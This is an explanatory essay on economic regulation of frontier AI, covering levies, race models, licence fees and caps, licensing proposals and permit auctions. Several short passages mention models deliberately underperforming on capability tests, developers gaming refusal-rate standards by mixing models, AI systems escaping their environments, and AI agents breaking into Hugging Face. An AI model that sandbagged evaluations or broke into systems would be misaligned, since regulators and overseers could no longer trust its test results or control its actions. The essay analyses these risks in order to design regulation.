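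At a rate of 83%, the same sharing leaves 667 for first place and 533 for second, and neither developer has any reason to take risks. The leader also gains, because it now earns 667 for certain instead of having a 25% chance of earning 1,000, an average of 250. Bova and colleagues find that developers often prefer a strong clause to none, and that the clause is more attractive when races are dangerous. To stop developers from benefiting without paying, they suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed.

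The result depends on high rates. In the $5 trillion example, the company gives away just under 10% of its profit, which at a w of 0.4 raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 25% to 27%. The prize is also fixed in the model, but a developer that receives half the pool whether it wins or loses has much less reason to invest in AI, or to search its models for valuable capabilities. A winner might also break its promise, since it could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. A compulsory levy removes the need to persuade developers to join, but the state would still have to collect from the winner.

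### How much of the haste comes from competition

A levy that narrows the gap can help only to the extent that competition makes developers hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two causes of this hurry. Developers compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its own speed adds. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

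Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that difference in risk if it is done first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. These numbers illustrate a scenario, for which Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that the developers race at the assumed speed. Gan doesn't model a levy, but the result suggests that narrowing the prize could matter more than making developers pay for the risk they add.

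Compulsory testing alone would not slow this race, because each developer would still gain as much by speeding up. Publishing research would slow it, because if every developer shared its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns rivals who learn how far behind they are, whereas Gan considers rivals who can copy the leader's work and catch up.

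In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

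The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. If developers behave similarly, a levy that changes only a developer's own cost of taking risks may do less than one that also restrains its rivals. This inference is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance and the participants weren't running AI companies.

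### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

A charge on computing power raises the cost of testing, but also of racing. Jensen's 2023 model, mentioned earlier for its results on subsidies, compares these effects. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets the prize, the others get nothing, and a disaster hurts everyone.

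Three numbers determine the result. Safety rises with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, performance rises with computing power at a rate β, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes it to keep a system safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead developers to use four times as much computing power for both purposes. Performance then doubles. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so a levy that reversed the change would make a disaster less likely. If θ is 0.5, those odds rise by about 41%, and the same levy would make a disaster more likely.

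Jensen thinks a significant conflict between performance and safety is probably the more likely case, but doesn't measure θ. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and needed tighter restrictions. This suggests that θ is above zero, but doesn't show whether it is large enough for a charge to help.

If the state can set a different price for each developer, a large enough subsidy to one of them makes a disaster as unlikely as the state wishes. The others can no longer keep up, so the favoured developer has room to be careful. But a small subsidy may only intensify the race. Where safety and performance conflict strongly, Jensen recommends subsidising the more productive developer, because subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap between them and encourages both to neglect safety. These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers, not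 from proofs, and the model leaves out developers entering or leaving the race.

### Customers who pay for safer models

Competition can also encourage safety, if customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. One might be a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay the provider more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, or train the model further itself.

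Competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each hopes to gain at the others' expense. But fiercer competition can reduce this investment by leaving them less money to spend. The provider may invest too little because its safety work benefits every customer, but it bargains with each separately and captures only part of the benefit in fees. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards and fines for accidents raise safety spending but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at the public's expense. Having several providers lowers the fees without changing the amount of safety if customers find it hard to switch.

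In this model, a levy on the provider's fees that deducts running costs but not safety spending works like a loss of bargaining power. The provider keeps less of what its safety work earns, so it does less of that work. Customers that already do some safety training of their own would make up the whole difference.

Customers are much less likely to make up for missing tests of dangerous capabilities, because the travel agency loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer as developers add training data.

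### Untaxed rivals and relocation

A levy in one country may help developers that don't pay it, because they would have more money for chips and staff. Taxed developers might also move abroad. Jensen warns that governments may regulate too little because they want their own companies to win. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies that sign the windfall clause to stay competitive with those that don't.

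The objection is strongest in a country whose developers are narrowly ahead. Suppose a levy leaves the leader with less money for computing power and cuts its lead from 0.2 to 0.1. Under the race formula, the chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the levy instead slows the follower and the lead grows to 0.3, the chance rises to 37.5%.

Taxing only the leader also doesn't make the follower less reckless. The levy on profit above 200 raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 30% because it reduced what the follower could win by overtaking. If only the leader pays, the follower still compares 1,000 with 200, and the chance stays at 25% even if the lead doesn't shrink. Voluntary restraint has a similar limit in Gan's model, where rivals slow only part of the way when one developer slows down.

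One response is to charge nothing until profits are very large. Under the windfall clause's rates, a company in the 2060 example would owe nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, so a developer still racing would keep its money for chips and staff. Another response is for governments to copy Bova and colleagues' rule and start a levy only when every country with a leading developer has agreed to it, but any one of those countries could then block the levy.

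A single country can do more by basing its levy on where developers sell, as Irwin and colleagues propose for their token tax. A developer that moves its offices abroad still owes the levy on its sales in the country, and so does a foreign rival. If the follower would earn half its profits there, a 50% levy on half of its profit above 200 would leave it with 800 for first place. The chance of avoiding disaster would then rise from 25% to about 27%, less than the 30% under a worldwide levy, because its profits abroad would go untaxed.

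A levy charged by place of sale misses developers that give their models away or work only for a foreign government, and a developer might leave a small market rather than pay. None of these economic models estimates how many developers would move or withdraw. Revenue is easier to assign to a country than profit, because one training run serves customers everywhere and tax offices would have to divide its cost among countries to calculate the profit in each. A government that taxed revenue for that reason could offset the harm to testing with a tax credit for tests run in any country.

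## Licence fees and caps on development

A levy on revenue can discourage testing because the state takes a share of the developer's sales but doesn't share its costs. A fixed licence fee avoids this problem, since the developer pays the same amount however much it sells or spends. In the first example of the basic model, a developer that doesn't test expects dangers to cost it 60. One that tests expects to pay 40, made up of 20 for the test, 8 for repairs and 12 for dangers that the test misses. A fee of 100 raises these totals to 160 and 140. Testing still saves the developer 20, so it still tests.

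The fee doesn't change how thoroughly the developer tests either. A developer that can choose its spending still spends 10.8 and finds 68% of dangers. The fee also doesn't discourage developers from searching for valuable capabilities, because a developer that finds one keeps the whole prize.

But a fixed fee doesn't help where the developer had too little reason to test without a levy. When withholding the model was the only remedy, the test was worth −4 without a levy and +20 under the 30% levy on revenue. A developer that has already paid a fixed fee still loses the full 1,000 by withholding, so the value stays at −4.

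### When a fixed fee changes the decision

A fee leaves testing unaffected only if the developer still enters the market. Suppose developing the model costs 700. In the first example, a developer that tests then expects a profit of 260, and one without the staff to test expects 240. A fee of 250 would keep out only the one that can't test. In the withholding example, a developer that skips the test expects 180 and one that tests expects 176, so a fee of 178 would keep out only the one that tests. The fee has to fall in a narrow range to have either effect. A fee above that range would keep out both developers.

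When the fee is due matters more. A developer that pays before training can't get the money back by withholding the model, but one that pays only on release saves the fee by withholding. A release fee of 300 lowers the cost of withholding from 1,000 to 700 and raises the value of evaluation to +20, just as the 30% levy on revenue does. Any release fee above 50 would make this test worthwhile.

As with that levy, the improvement disappears if the developer's assets of 1,200 include the 1,000 from this model. A fee due before training is worse in this case. Paying 100 in advance leaves the developer with 1,100 to lose, while withholding the model still costs 1,000. The test is then worth 0.08 × (1,100 − 1,000) − 20 = −12. A regulator that charges a large fee in advance may want proof that the developer can still pay for harm.

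### Koh and Sanguanmoo's model

A licence fee doesn't limit how far a licensed developer takes the technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that best protects the public when a regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn during development.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. The developer chooses a level of development, which could mean the size of an AI model or how widely people use it. More development is better for everyone if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful, and nobody can undo development. The developer is more willing to take risks than the public, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it is racing against rivals. The developer also learns more than the regulator as development proceeds.

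The regulator sets a charge for each level at which the developer might stop. The charge can't depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful. The regulator judges each schedule of charges by assuming the way of learning that would leave the public worst off.

An invented example shows how this works. The technology has a 90% chance of being safe and can reach level 60. Each level earns the developer 10 if the technology is safe and costs it 30 if it is dangerous. The public gains or loses the same amounts, and also suffers extra harm of 5 times the square of the level if the technology is dangerous. Before it learns anything, the developer expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 from each level, so without regulation it goes all the way to 60. At level l the public expects to gain

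6l − 0.5l²

which is largest at level 6, where it equals 18.

According to Theorem 1 in the paper's first version, from August 2024, the best guarantee comes from a fixed fee, with no further charge up to a cap and a ban on development beyond it. The fee counts as a benefit to the regulator in that version, so the cap maximises the combined expected gains of the public and the developer, and the fee takes everything the developer expects to earn. In the example, the cap is at level 12 and the fee is 72, but the public's expected gain apart from the fee is zero.

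The revised version of November 2025 treats payments as transfers that make society no richer, so the fee drops out of the calculation, and the cap is at level 6. The fee only raises money, and only the cap limits danger. The comparison also shows that relying on licences for revenue is risky, because a state that wants a larger fee has a reason to allow more development.

### Why there is no charge below the cap

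With no charge on further development, the developer stops when it thinks the chance of danger is above 25%, because developing the next level would then lose money on average. The public would want to stop at that point or earlier, because it also suffers the extra harm. So whenever the developer chooses to stop, the public would want the same if the public knew what the developer knows.

A charge on each level can make the developer and the public disagree about when to stop. If the developer owes 3 per level, it stops once the chance of danger passes 17.5%, but at level 1 the public would want it to continue until the chance reached 20%. A developer that puts the chance at 18% therefore stops too early for the public. A fixed fee avoids this because the developer owes the same amount wherever it stops.

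### Why the cap is needed

The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a developer may learn enough to keep going, but not enough for the public to want it to. The table compares three rules in the example. The levy is 7 per level, and the amounts shown are the public's expected gain, excluding revenue from the levy. The developer gets the test free before starting and gives up the technology if the test finds a danger.

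| What the developer's test finds | No rule | Levy of 7 per level | Cap at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | −1,440 | 0 | +18 |
| One third of dangers | −780 | −780 | +30 |
| Every danger | +540 | +540 | +54 |

Without a test, the developer doesn't start, because it expects to earn 6 per level and would owe a levy of 7. After a clean result on the weak test, it raises its estimate of the chance that the technology is safe from 90% to 93%. It then expects to earn about 7.24 per level, just enough to cover the levy, so it goes to level 60. The public loses 780 on average and the levy raises only about 400, so the weak test leaves the public much worse off than no test would.

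Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. In their full worst case, bad news can arrive at any level, and every level without bad news makes the developer a little more confident, just enough for it to continue. A linear levy, which charges the same for each level, raises the confidence the developer needs to continue. Bad news then has to arrive faster in the worst case for its absence to reassure the developer enough, but the process is otherwise the same.

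The first version of the paper also shows how a difference in caution between the developer and the public can make the expected loss unlimited. If *a* measures the developer's aversion to risk and *b* the public's, then without regulation the chance that a danger first appears at level *l* can fall as slowly as e^(−2al), while the public's loss grows like e^(bl). When *b* is more than twice *a*, the loss grows faster than the chance shrinks, so the expected loss has no upper limit as the highest possible level rises.

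Poor elicitation can produce this kind of optimism. A developer that tests badly and finds nothing has learned a little, and may treat the clean result as permission to go further. The cap limits the harm from that mistake no matter how good the test is. But if the test finds every danger, the cap reduces the public's gain from 540 to 54, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### Levies that rise with development

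A levy can protect the public in a similar way if its marginal rate rises steeply enough. Suppose the marginal rate equals the level of development already reached, so the total bill at level 6 is 18. A developer that learns nothing stops at level 6, and the public gains 18, as under the cap. With the weak test the public gains 33, and with the perfect test it gains 90. This levy is better than the cap whenever the developer learns something, because the developer can go further after good news.

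The difficulty is that the regulator has to know how much the developer stands to earn. If a safe technology brings the developer 20 per level instead of 10, an untested developer goes to level 15, where the public's expected loss is 22.5. Under the cap, the public still gains 18.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the cap gives the best guarantee even when the regulator doesn't know the developer's payoffs. Among rules that don't alternate between charging and rewarding further development, it also does at least as well in every case as any other rule with that guarantee. They acknowledge that a levy with a varying rate could be the best rule if the regulator learned nothing but knew exactly how the developer would learn, though the right rates would depend heavily on that knowledge.

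Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, finds that for goods whose consumption harms others, the choice between a tax and a ceiling also depends on what the regulator knows. A ceiling on consumption gives the best worst-case outcome if the regulator doesn't know how people's demand is related to the harm they do. If the regulator at least knows whether heavier users do more or less harm, a uniform tax can be best. The result concerns consumers rather than AI developers.

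### When the developer has to pay for its tests

Tests cost money, and a developer can choose how much to learn. Theorem 1B in the first version of the paper shows that the same fee and cap still give the best guarantee in this case, even though the regulator doesn't know what information costs the developer.

The theorem guarantees the public what it would gain if nobody tested, because the worst case for the regulator is a developer that finds information too expensive and buys none. In the example where revenue doesn't count, that gain is 18. The theorem doesn't show that the cap makes developers test, or that they test as much as the public would like.

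A cap prevents the worst outcomes, but it also leaves the developer with less at stake and so less reason to pay for testing. At level 6, a danger costs the developer 180, so a perfect test is worth 0.1 × 180 = 18 to it. If the test costs 20, the developer doesn't buy it, even though it would bring the public another 36. At level 60, a danger would cost the developer 1,800, so the same test would be worth 180 and the developer would buy it.

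### Caps that move with the regulator's knowledge

The regulator can set a better cap if it also has information about the danger. In Theorem 3 of the first version, the cap rises or falls with the regulator's information, and this kind of cap is the main result of the revised paper. Suppose the regulator sees the result of the weak test. If the test finds a danger, the regulator lowers the cap to zero. If the test finds nothing, the regulator raises the cap from level 6 to about 10.5, and the public's expected gain rises from 30 to 37. If the regulator could see the result of a perfect test, it could let a safe technology go to level 60, and the public would gain 540 instead of 54.

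The gain depends on the regulator having its own evidence. A developer that wants a higher cap would report a clean result whether or not it had one, and Koh and Sanguanmoo find that asking for such reports doesn't improve the guarantee. Unlike the developer's private test, an evaluation that the regulator can trust allows the regulator to relax the cap on safe systems, which also benefits the developer.

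Developers might also try to get the cap changed by stopping early and waiting for better terms. In the model this fails, because a developer that stops below the cap reveals that it has seen bad news. The regulator infers that development has already passed the level the public prefers, so it has no reason to offer better terms. Among the rules that give the best guarantee when learning and payoffs are unknown, the moving cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace.

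### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

How fast a developer should go depends on how people find out about dangers. In *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study learning by waiting, in which the passage of time reveals the risk. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans studies learning by doing, in which people learn by developing or using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo make this classification in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

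The two kinds of learning can point to opposite policies. In the example, suppose people learn after a year whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody develops it, and a year's delay reduces the gains by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 540 = 486 to the public. Now suppose people learn this only when development reaches level 3, so waiting reveals nothing. Developing to level 3 causes the public a loss of 135 if the technology is dangerous, or 13.5 on average, which leaves an overall gain of 526.5. But if the danger doesn't show until level 30, the average loss is 540, which cancels out the gain.

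Both earlier papers assume that the developer knows no more than everyone else and that the regulator knows how learning works. These assumptions make it easier to design a tax that reflects the risk. A developer with private information can still go too far under such a tax, as the levy of 7 per level shows.

*Technology Speed Limits* combines the two kinds of learning. Under its rule, the regulator caps how much development a developer can add in each period and updates the cap as it learns. This speed limit again gives the best guarantee, and the developer may go more slowly if it wants to wait for news. Slower development can also give people time to make a dangerous technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit adjusted for this is still the best rule.

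They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that policy action might still be some way off because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm.

Evaluation is a third way to learn about a model's dangers, besides waiting for time or use to reveal them. Testers can study the model at the level it has reached, before the developer releases it or trains a larger one. This works only for dangers that a test can bring out.

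### How well the model fits AI

A cap requires a measure of development, and the obvious one is training compute. But as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. A cap on measured capability would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason to make their models do badly in tests.

The assumption that development is irreversible fits some steps better than others. A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. But it can restrict a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did with Astra. Training also looks reversible, since a developer can delete a model, but thieves may have copied it first, and others may have learned how to build one.

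Setting the fee is also difficult because the regulator needs to know the developer's expected gain to take all of it. If the regulator sets the fee at 72 and the developer expects to gain only 60, the developer stays out. In the first version of the paper, the regulator is uncertain about the developer and bases the fee on the least profitable case it thinks possible. An auction could let developers set the fee by bidding, and a fee that only recovers the regulator's costs requires no estimate of profits.

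Another assumption is that the developer can't control what the regulator learns at each level. But a developer that wants a higher cap could give outside evaluators only short or limited access, so the regulator would have to set the terms of access itself.

### Liability in addition to a cap

The model also excludes payments that depend on whether harm occurs, such as compensation or fines after a disaster. Gans has proposed this kind of liability for AI. Besides the usual objections, such as weak courts and limited liability, Koh and Sanguanmoo raise one specific to new technologies. The regulator can't tell whether a technology is harmful until development has gone far enough to show it, and by then the damage may already have happened.

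An appendix to the first version shows that making the developer pay up to a limit reduces its conflict with the public's interests but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer in the example must pay for the extra harm but can pay at most 500. Up to level 10 it can pay in full, and its interests match the public's. At level 60 the extra harm is 18,000, but the developer's expected payment is only 0.1 × 500 = 50. It expects to earn 360 before paying, so it goes to level 60.

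A cap and liability work better together. The cap keeps the extra harm at level 6 to only 180, which the developer can pay. Liability then raises the value of a perfect test to the developer from 18 to 36, restoring the reason to test that the cap had weakened, so the developer buys the test for 20. This combination fails if even a low level of development can cause harm far beyond what the developer owns.

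### A proposed AI licensing scheme

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences and mentions no fee. ControlAI is an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut a system down |
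| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second | Tracking their hardware and checking who their customers are |
| Application | Developers that build on a licensed model | Keeping the modified model within the safety rules |

The first two thresholds complement each other. A data centre just below the compute threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training threshold. Ten such centres working together could reach it in about four months, but the developer would still need a training licence.

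The training licence resembles the moving cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. Developers may go up to the threshold freely, and the regulator decides whether they may go further based on what it knows. Unlike the cap, the threshold can be crossed with a licence, so the public's protection depends on the conditions the regulator attaches to each licence.

Some of those conditions would give developers a reason not to look. An application would get automatic approval unless it significantly increased the model's capabilities. A developer that found such an increase might have to report it and wait for a decision. In the first example of the basic model, the test would become unprofitable if the wait cost the developer more than 250, as it did with a surcharge of that size.

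The proposed bans would discourage testing more strongly. They cover AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment they run in, even those below the thresholds. The regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and seek criminal penalties. A developer that had to report a positive test for self-improvement could lose the whole model, so it would prefer not to run the test.

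The scheme would therefore need tests that the developer can't avoid or weaken. ControlAI wants national AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI, to become independent regulators with the power to enforce safety standards. An institute that does its own testing could enforce a ban without relying on what developers choose to test for.

### Licences that depend on test results

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) design licences for a regulator that can test a model only from the outside and sees a limited number of results. The aim is for developers that meet a standard to enter the market and for others to choose to stay out. Each developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that caps its price based on the test evidence.

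Suppose the licence fee is 100, and a licensed developer earns 150 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A model that meets the standard passes 90% of the time, so its developer expects to earn 135 and pays the fee. A model that doesn't meet the standard passes 50% of the time, so its developer expects to earn 75 and doesn't apply. The regulator doesn't have to prove which models meet the standard, because developers that know their own models apply only if theirs does.

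This kind of fee can encourage a developer to test its own model before entering. If it thinks the model has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, it expects to gain 23 by entering without checking, and 28 by checking first and entering only if the model meets the standard. The check is worth 5 because it saves the developer from paying a fee it doesn't expect to recover. An ordinary fixed fee doesn't have this effect, since the developer's earnings after entry don't depend on a test.

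Singh and colleagues prove that the scheme works only for standards under which any random mixture of failing models also fails. Suppose the standard requires a model to refuse 80% of dangerous requests about biology and 80% of those about hacking. One model refuses every biology request but only 70% of hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random would refuse 85% of both kinds and pass, without having improved either model. If the regulator rejects this mixture, it also has to reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 85% of both. Two standards that can each be enforced this way separately therefore can't always be enforced together.

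The paper's experiments test models for fairness and for reliance on misleading patterns in data, not for dangerous capabilities. In a test for dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could make a dangerous model look harmless, and its developer would then receive the more profitable licence.

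## Auctions for permission and for safety

A regulator that limits the number of licences has to choose which developers get them. It can hold a permit auction, in which developers bid money for permission to train or release a model. It can also hold a safety auction, in which developers compete to make their models safer and the regulator rewards the best.

### Testing before and after the sale

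Once a developer has paid for a permit, the payment has no effect on the value of testing, for the same reason that a fixed licence fee has none. But bidding can push the price close to the permit's full value, and paying such a large fee in advance leaves the developer with less to lose by releasing a dangerous model.

A developer can gain more by testing before the permit sale than after it. In the example where withholding the model is the only remedy, suppose a release permit costs 700 and the developer has enough other money to pay damages of 1,200. If it buys the permit and releases a dangerous model, it earns 1,000 and pays out 1,900, a loss of 900. If it finds the danger first, it doesn't bid and avoids this loss. The test is therefore worth 0.08 × 900 − 20 = +52 before the sale, but −4 after it. A right to resell the permit would make the later test more valuable. If the developer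 could get 300 for an unused permit, withholding the model would cost it only 700, and the later test would be worth +20.

A developer can run such a test only on a model that already exists, so when it bids for a permit to train a new model, it can test only earlier or smaller ones. But a regulator that controls only the release may act too late, because a model can be stolen or leaked before it is released, as Anderljung and colleagues point out.

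### Why a careless bidder wins

In the first example of the basic model, a developer earns 1,000. A developer that tests expects 40 in costs and losses, so it values a permit at 960. One that ignores its expected losses values the permit at 1,000 and wins an open auction by bidding just over 960.

The winner has overpaid, because without a test, dangers will cost it 60 on average, which makes the permit worth only 940 to it. The winner may not learn this from experience, because nine times out of ten there is no danger and it makes a profit of 40. The public bears a larger loss. If an undetected danger does 5,000 of harm, the expected harm is 500 with the careless winner and 100 with the careful developer. In return, the state gets at most 40 more for the permit.

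A developer might ignore its losses because it wrongly believes its model is safe. Or it might know the risk but own so little that victims couldn't collect damages from it. The table shows how much each kind of developer would bid under four possible repairs, assuming the 600 lost to an undetected danger is compensation to victims.

| Rule | Believes its model is safe | Can't pay damages | Careful |
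|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000, no test | 1,000, no test | 960, tests |
| Entry condition: every bidder must test and repair | 980, tests | 972, tests | 960, tests |
| Bond of 600, paid to victims if there is harm and otherwise returned | 1,000, no test | 960, tests | 960, tests |
| Insurance, at 60 for an untested model and 12 for a tested one | 968, tests | 960, tests | 960, tests |
| Safety score that adds 50 to the bid of a developer that tests and repairs | 1,030, tests | 1,022, tests | 1,010, tests |

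The overconfident developer wins the auction under every rule. Three of the repairs still protect the public because they get the developer to test. The bond does not protect it, because a developer that sees no danger expects to get the whole bond back.

A bond does give a reason to test to a developer that knows the risk but couldn't otherwise pay for the harm, because the developer can still lose the bond after the sale, unlike its winning bid. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest a similar deposit, which the developer would get back with interest if its model had caused no safety issues after a set period. The rules would have to specify that the developer forfeits the deposit only for harm. If it also lost the deposit by reporting a danger, the deposit would discourage testing, just as a surcharge on confirmed dangers does. The cost of tying up money also limits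 how large a bond can be. At an interest rate of 5%, a bond of 5,000 would cost the developer 250 a year.

Insurance works even on an overconfident developer because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters to base an estimate on, and they would limit how much they cover.

All the repairs except the bond also require someone who can tell a thorough test from an empty one. If an empty test that costs nothing earned the 50 points, the overconfident developer would score 1,050 and win without having looked for anything.

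### What oil companies know when they bid

The American government auctions leases to explore for oil and gas under the sea. By the end of 1970 it had auctioned 7.1 million acres and collected $5.6 billion (in 1972 dollars) in bids, royalties and rent. These sales show how bidders behave when some know more than others.

*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) examines drainage leases sold between 1959 and 1969. A drainage lease covers a tract next to one where a company has already found a deposit. The neighbouring company has data from its own wells, while other bidders have at best seismic surveys and whatever they can observe of production next door. Hendricks and Porter found strong evidence that neighbours knew more than other bidders about a lease's value and coordinated their bids with one another. Both groups bid as the theory of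 auctions with unequal information predicts.

An invented example shows what that theory predicts. A tract is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and only the neighbour knows which. An outsider that always bid the average value of 50 would lose money, because it would win every dry tract and the neighbour would outbid it whenever there was oil. The outsider therefore stays away half the time and otherwise bids less than 50. On average, it makes no profit, the neighbour makes 25 and the state gets 25. If the government published the neighbour's data and the two companies competed, the state would get the full 50.

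An auction can therefore encourage companies to investigate before they bid, but they profit only if they keep what they learn to themselves. A developer could do the same with what it discovered about how profitable or dangerous the next generation of models would be. Publishing evaluation results before the sale would protect less informed bidders and raise more money, but it would also remove the private gain from investigating.

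The analogy is imperfect because an oil tract is worth much the same to whichever company wins it. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* confirms that this shared value is important in offshore auctions. Developers with AI permits would all face the same uncertain demand, but each would train a different model with different dangers.

A company that buys a lease may not explore it promptly. Hendricks and Porter, in *Determinants of the Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling*, studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico sold between 1954 and 1990, on tracts with no known deposit next door. Models in which owners decide independently when to drill predicted the owners' behaviour better than models in which they cooperate. Companies can learn about their own tracts from another company's well, so each has a reason to let somebody else drill first. Developers with similar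 AI models might likewise wait for a rival to pay for the first thorough test.

The auction can also affect exploration by revealing information. The government publishes the losing bids, and in sales between 2000 and 2019, winners explored more often when those bids were high. The winners seem to have learned from the bids what their rivals thought of the tract.

*Not Knowing the Competition* quotes a finding by Haile, Hendricks and Porter that 93% of the offshore tracts sold in 1998–2002 drew only one or two bids. An auction of AI permits could also draw few bids, since there are so few frontier developers. The government can protect itself by refusing low bids. Between 1954 and 1979 it rejected the highest bid on 9% of leases on unexplored tracts and 18% of leases near known deposits. A regulator with a similar power could refuse the highest bidder for an AI permit on safety grounds.

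### Bids compared with royalties

Oil companies pay their bid at the auction and a royalty on whatever they later produce. Suppose a company owns a lease where drilling would cost 40 and yield oil worth 45 on average. Without a royalty, it drills regardless of what it paid for the lease, because it expects to gain 5. With a royalty of one sixth, it doesn't drill, because it would keep only 37.5 of the 45. A state that takes a share of the income can avoid this by bearing the same share of the costs, as Norway did with its exploration refund.

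Royalties have an advantage when bidders are unequally informed, because they depend on the oil actually found. In the example of the neighbour and the outsider, a royalty of one sixth reduces the neighbour's average profit from 25 to about 21. It raises the state's income from 25 to about 29, provided the winner still drills.

A royalty on an AI permit would be a levy on revenue, so it could discourage or encourage testing in the same ways.

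### Proposals to sell or trade AI permits

Few people have proposed auctioning or trading permits for AI, and no government appears to have adopted such a scheme. Most licensing proposals, including those from ControlAI and from Anderljung and colleagues, set conditions for a licence without bidding.

One exception is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for how governments could manage very powerful AI. Countries cap their production of computing power and robots, auction permits that companies can then trade, and use the revenue to pay citizens a dividend. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production can grow at most fourfold a year, and a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032. The reviewer expects the caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, because per-person limits would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object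 to limits based on what each country already has.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the scheme to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies have to buy the permits before they build anything. As described, the permit price doesn't depend on how safely a company uses its chips. Like a direct charge on computing, the permits would also make computing power for tests more expensive.

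*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closer to scoring permits on safety. A regulator would cap the computing power used for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits each developer needed. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power and a permit for one unit costs 3. A developer with an ordinary evaluation would pay 300. The developer would pay 240 if a good evaluation lowered the permit requirement by 20%, and 360 if a poor one raised it by 20%.

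This adjustment could also solve the selection problem. Without it, the careless developer in the earlier example could buy a permit from the careful one for any price between 960 and 1,000, even if the regulator had given the permits away. If the careless developer needed 5% more permits for the same run, it could pay at most 952 for each, so the careful developer would keep its own.

The scheme depends on accurate evaluations. If every developer qualified for the 20% reduction, the same number of permits would allow 25% more computing, so an evaluation that missed a danger would also let the developer train on a larger scale. Developers need the permits before the new model exists, so evaluators would have to judge earlier models and planned safeguards. Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold, and that the European carbon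 market issued too many permits at first, which made the price crash.

Two other proposals are easy to confuse with these. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies trade allowances for running AI models, to save energy and help smaller firms compete. The economist Paul Milgrom is helping to build an exchange for computing power, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025). Its buyers would get the use of chips, not permission to train a model.

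### An auction in which developers compete on safety

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bornstein, Che and colleagues propose an auction in which developers bid by spending money to make their models comply with safety rules. The regulator announces a minimum compliance score, a deadline and an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on raising its model's score, then submits the model. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and approves the others for release. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the reward to the developer of the higher-scoring model in each pair.

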